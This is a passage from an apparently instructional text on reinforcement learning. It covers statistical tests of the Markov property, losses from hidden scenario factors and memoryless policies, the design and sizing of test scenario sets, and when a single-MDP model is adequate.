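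In *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020) developed a formal statistical test of whether a process is Markov. One model predicts the next state from the present, and another predicts the previous state and action. If the process is Markov, the errors of the two models are unrelated. The test applies many random wave-shaped functions to the data, so it can detect nonlinear relationships as well as linear ones. For the reversed motor, though, the contributions of left and right pushes cancel in the test's average, so a tester would have to analyze the two directions separately.

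Shi and colleagues applied their test to records of six people with type 1 diabetes. They started with one hour of measurements in the state and added earlier hours until the test no longer rejected the Markov property, which happened at four hours. They then estimated how well insulin policies based on different amounts of history would perform. The estimates were −90.8 with one hour, −57.5 with two, −52.6 with four and −59.6 with ten, where higher is better. Too much history can hurt performance because the policy has to learn from more inputs with the same data. *Testing for the Markov Property in Time Series* (2023) uses a similar step-by-step procedure for data without actions.

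If the test keeps rejecting the Markov property as the history grows, Shi and colleagues conclude that the system is a POMDP. It is less safe to conclude that the system is not a POMDP when the test stops rejecting. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the Markov property amounts to a series of independence conditions, which are hard to test when the state is continuous.

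The choice of records matters as much as the test. A single cart with fixed wiring is Markov, so the records must cover many scenarios. They must also contain informative actions, since the wiring can't be learned from a cart that nobody pushes. Shi and colleagues also assume that whoever chose the actions used only the recorded state. Logs from operators who acted on other information violate this assumption.

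### Does the better forecast change the action?

History improved the predictions for poles of different weights, but the right move stayed the same. To measure whether a factor matters for decisions, let Q_c(s, a) be the return in scenario c if the policy takes action a in state s and a context-aware policy takes over afterwards. The loss from having to choose one action for all contexts is

L(s) = Σ_c P(c | s) · max_a Q_c(s, a) − max_a Σ_c P(c | s) · Q_c(s, a).

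If the same action is best in every context, L is zero. In the ten-step example at equal odds, knowing the scenario is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 at each step. This adds up to 8, the sum of the identification and memory losses. In general, a memoryless policy's shortfall is at least the sum of L over the states it visits, provided that P(c | s) matches how often each context occurs in those visits at that time step.

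A designer can estimate Q_c by running the simulator from the same state under several contexts. Each estimate needs many runs, because taking the maximum of noisy estimates separately for each context makes L look larger than it is.

### Choosing the test scenarios

For environments that generate a level from a random seed, Kirk and colleagues distinguish three protocols: training on one level, on a small fixed set, or on all levels except a few held out for testing. The third mainly checks that the policy has not memorized its levels, so it can't show how much a small training set reduces performance on new ones. Seeds also have no meaningful order, so designers can't test interpolation or extrapolation without access to the underlying factors that vary between levels.

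When the factors are measurable, the designer can build separate test sets for values between the training points, values beyond them, and new combinations of familiar values. Kirk and colleagues expect the greatest difficulty with categories that never occurred in training. Reversed wiring would be such a category if training left it out, so both wirings belong in the training set. The test can then combine each wiring with unfamiliar masses.

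A hidden factor can hurt performance even on the training scenarios. A drop from the training scenarios to new ones in the same range points to sampling loss, and a further drop outside that range points to distribution shift. The designer should also run reference policies on all three sets, because the new scenarios may simply be harder.

Many researchers report the *generalization gap*, the training return minus the test return. Kirk and colleagues recommend it only as a supplement to the test return, since a policy that acts randomly in both settings has no gap. A policy that fails because of a hidden factor can also have no gap.

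Results for each scenario are more useful than an average alone. The memoryless policy trained with A at 0.9 earns 10 in A and −10 in B. If A has probability 0.1 in deployment, we can calculate from these two numbers that the policy will average −8, without running another simulation.

### How many test scenarios are enough

Suppose a tester runs two policies on the same n scenarios and records the difference in return for each. If these differences have standard deviation σ, the margin of error for the average difference is about 1.96σ/√n at 95 percent confidence. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference Δ, the tester needs about

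n = 7.85 · (σ/Δ)².

If the tester instead runs each policy on its own random scenarios, σ² becomes the sum of the two policies' variances. The table applies this to results from Su and Petrik, with standard deviations in parentheses.

| Problem | Context-aware policy | Memoryless policy | Test runs per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment, 20 steps | 53,856 (14,796) | 42,566 (11,309) | 22 |
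| Inventory, 100 steps | 358 (51) | 348 (51) | 410 |
| River swim, 100 steps | 213 (95) | 207 (98) | 4,100 |

Testing both policies on the same scenarios can greatly reduce the number needed. If the two policies' returns in the inventory problem had a correlation of 0.9, about 41 shared scenarios would be enough instead of 410 separate ones.

Adding scenarios reduces the margin of error more than adding episodes in the same scenarios. Suppose the true difference between two policies varies across scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.2, and chance adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each episode. With 20 scenarios and 10 episodes in each, the margin of error is 0.10. Running 1,000 episodes in each would only reduce it to 0.09, but spreading the original 200 episodes across 200 scenarios would reduce it to 0.05.

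These margins apply to two finished policies. Showing that one training method is better than another also requires several training runs. If the average difference varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, the margin is 0.25 with three runs and 0.07 with ten, however many scenarios the tester uses.

Rare scenarios need separate attention because a small random test set can miss them. If a type of scenario makes up 5 percent of deployment, a random test set needs 59 scenarios to have a 95 percent chance of including it at least once. A policy that passes all of 28 tests, the number of households Salaorni and colleagues had, could still have a true failure rate of 10 percent. When the designer knows which scenarios are dangerous, choosing them deliberately takes far fewer tests than waiting for them to come up at random.

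### When a single-MDP model is adequate

The single-MDP model is correct if the current state and action contain everything about the scenario that helps predict the next state and reward. This holds if nothing is hidden, if the state always reveals the hidden factor, or if that factor changes independently at every step.

A wrong model can still be adequate if the scenarios are similar enough. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are the same functions in every scenario, and that the probability of any set of next states differs from the fitted model by at most ε. A wrong transition can cost at most one point in each remaining step. Over T steps, the model's estimate of a policy's return is therefore wrong by at most

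b = ε · T(T − 1)/2.

The estimate could be up to b too high for the policy that looks best and up to b too low for the one that is actually best, so the chosen policy falls short of the context-aware one by at most 2b in every scenario. For 24 hourly decisions and ε = 0.001, this bound is 0.55 points out of a possible 24. For ε = 0.01 it is 5.5 points, too much to be a useful guarantee. Steimle and colleagues found the same pattern in a machine maintenance problem. Averaging the models could be nearly optimal when they were similar, but tended to do worse as they diverged.

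If the scenarios differ more, the model may still lead to a good policy when the same actions are good in all of them, which keeps L close to zero in the states the policy visits. Very short episodes also remove the loss from lacking memory. In a one-step version of scenarios A and B, that loss is zero, although a sensor that revealed the scenario would be worth 0.8.

When the best action depends on the hidden factor, a single-MDP model is adequate only if a policy without memory loses little reward and the scenario frequencies stay close to those in training. The model's probabilities must also be fitted to data from a similar policy, because they depend on which policy collected the data.

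Even then, a small average loss can include a large loss in a rare scenario. If A has probability 0.99, the best memoryless policy in the ten-step example scores only 0.2 points less than the context-aware policy on average, but 20 points less whenever B occurs. A rare loss of that size may be acceptable for a battery used to trade electricity, but not for a controller whose failure in B would destroy the equipment.
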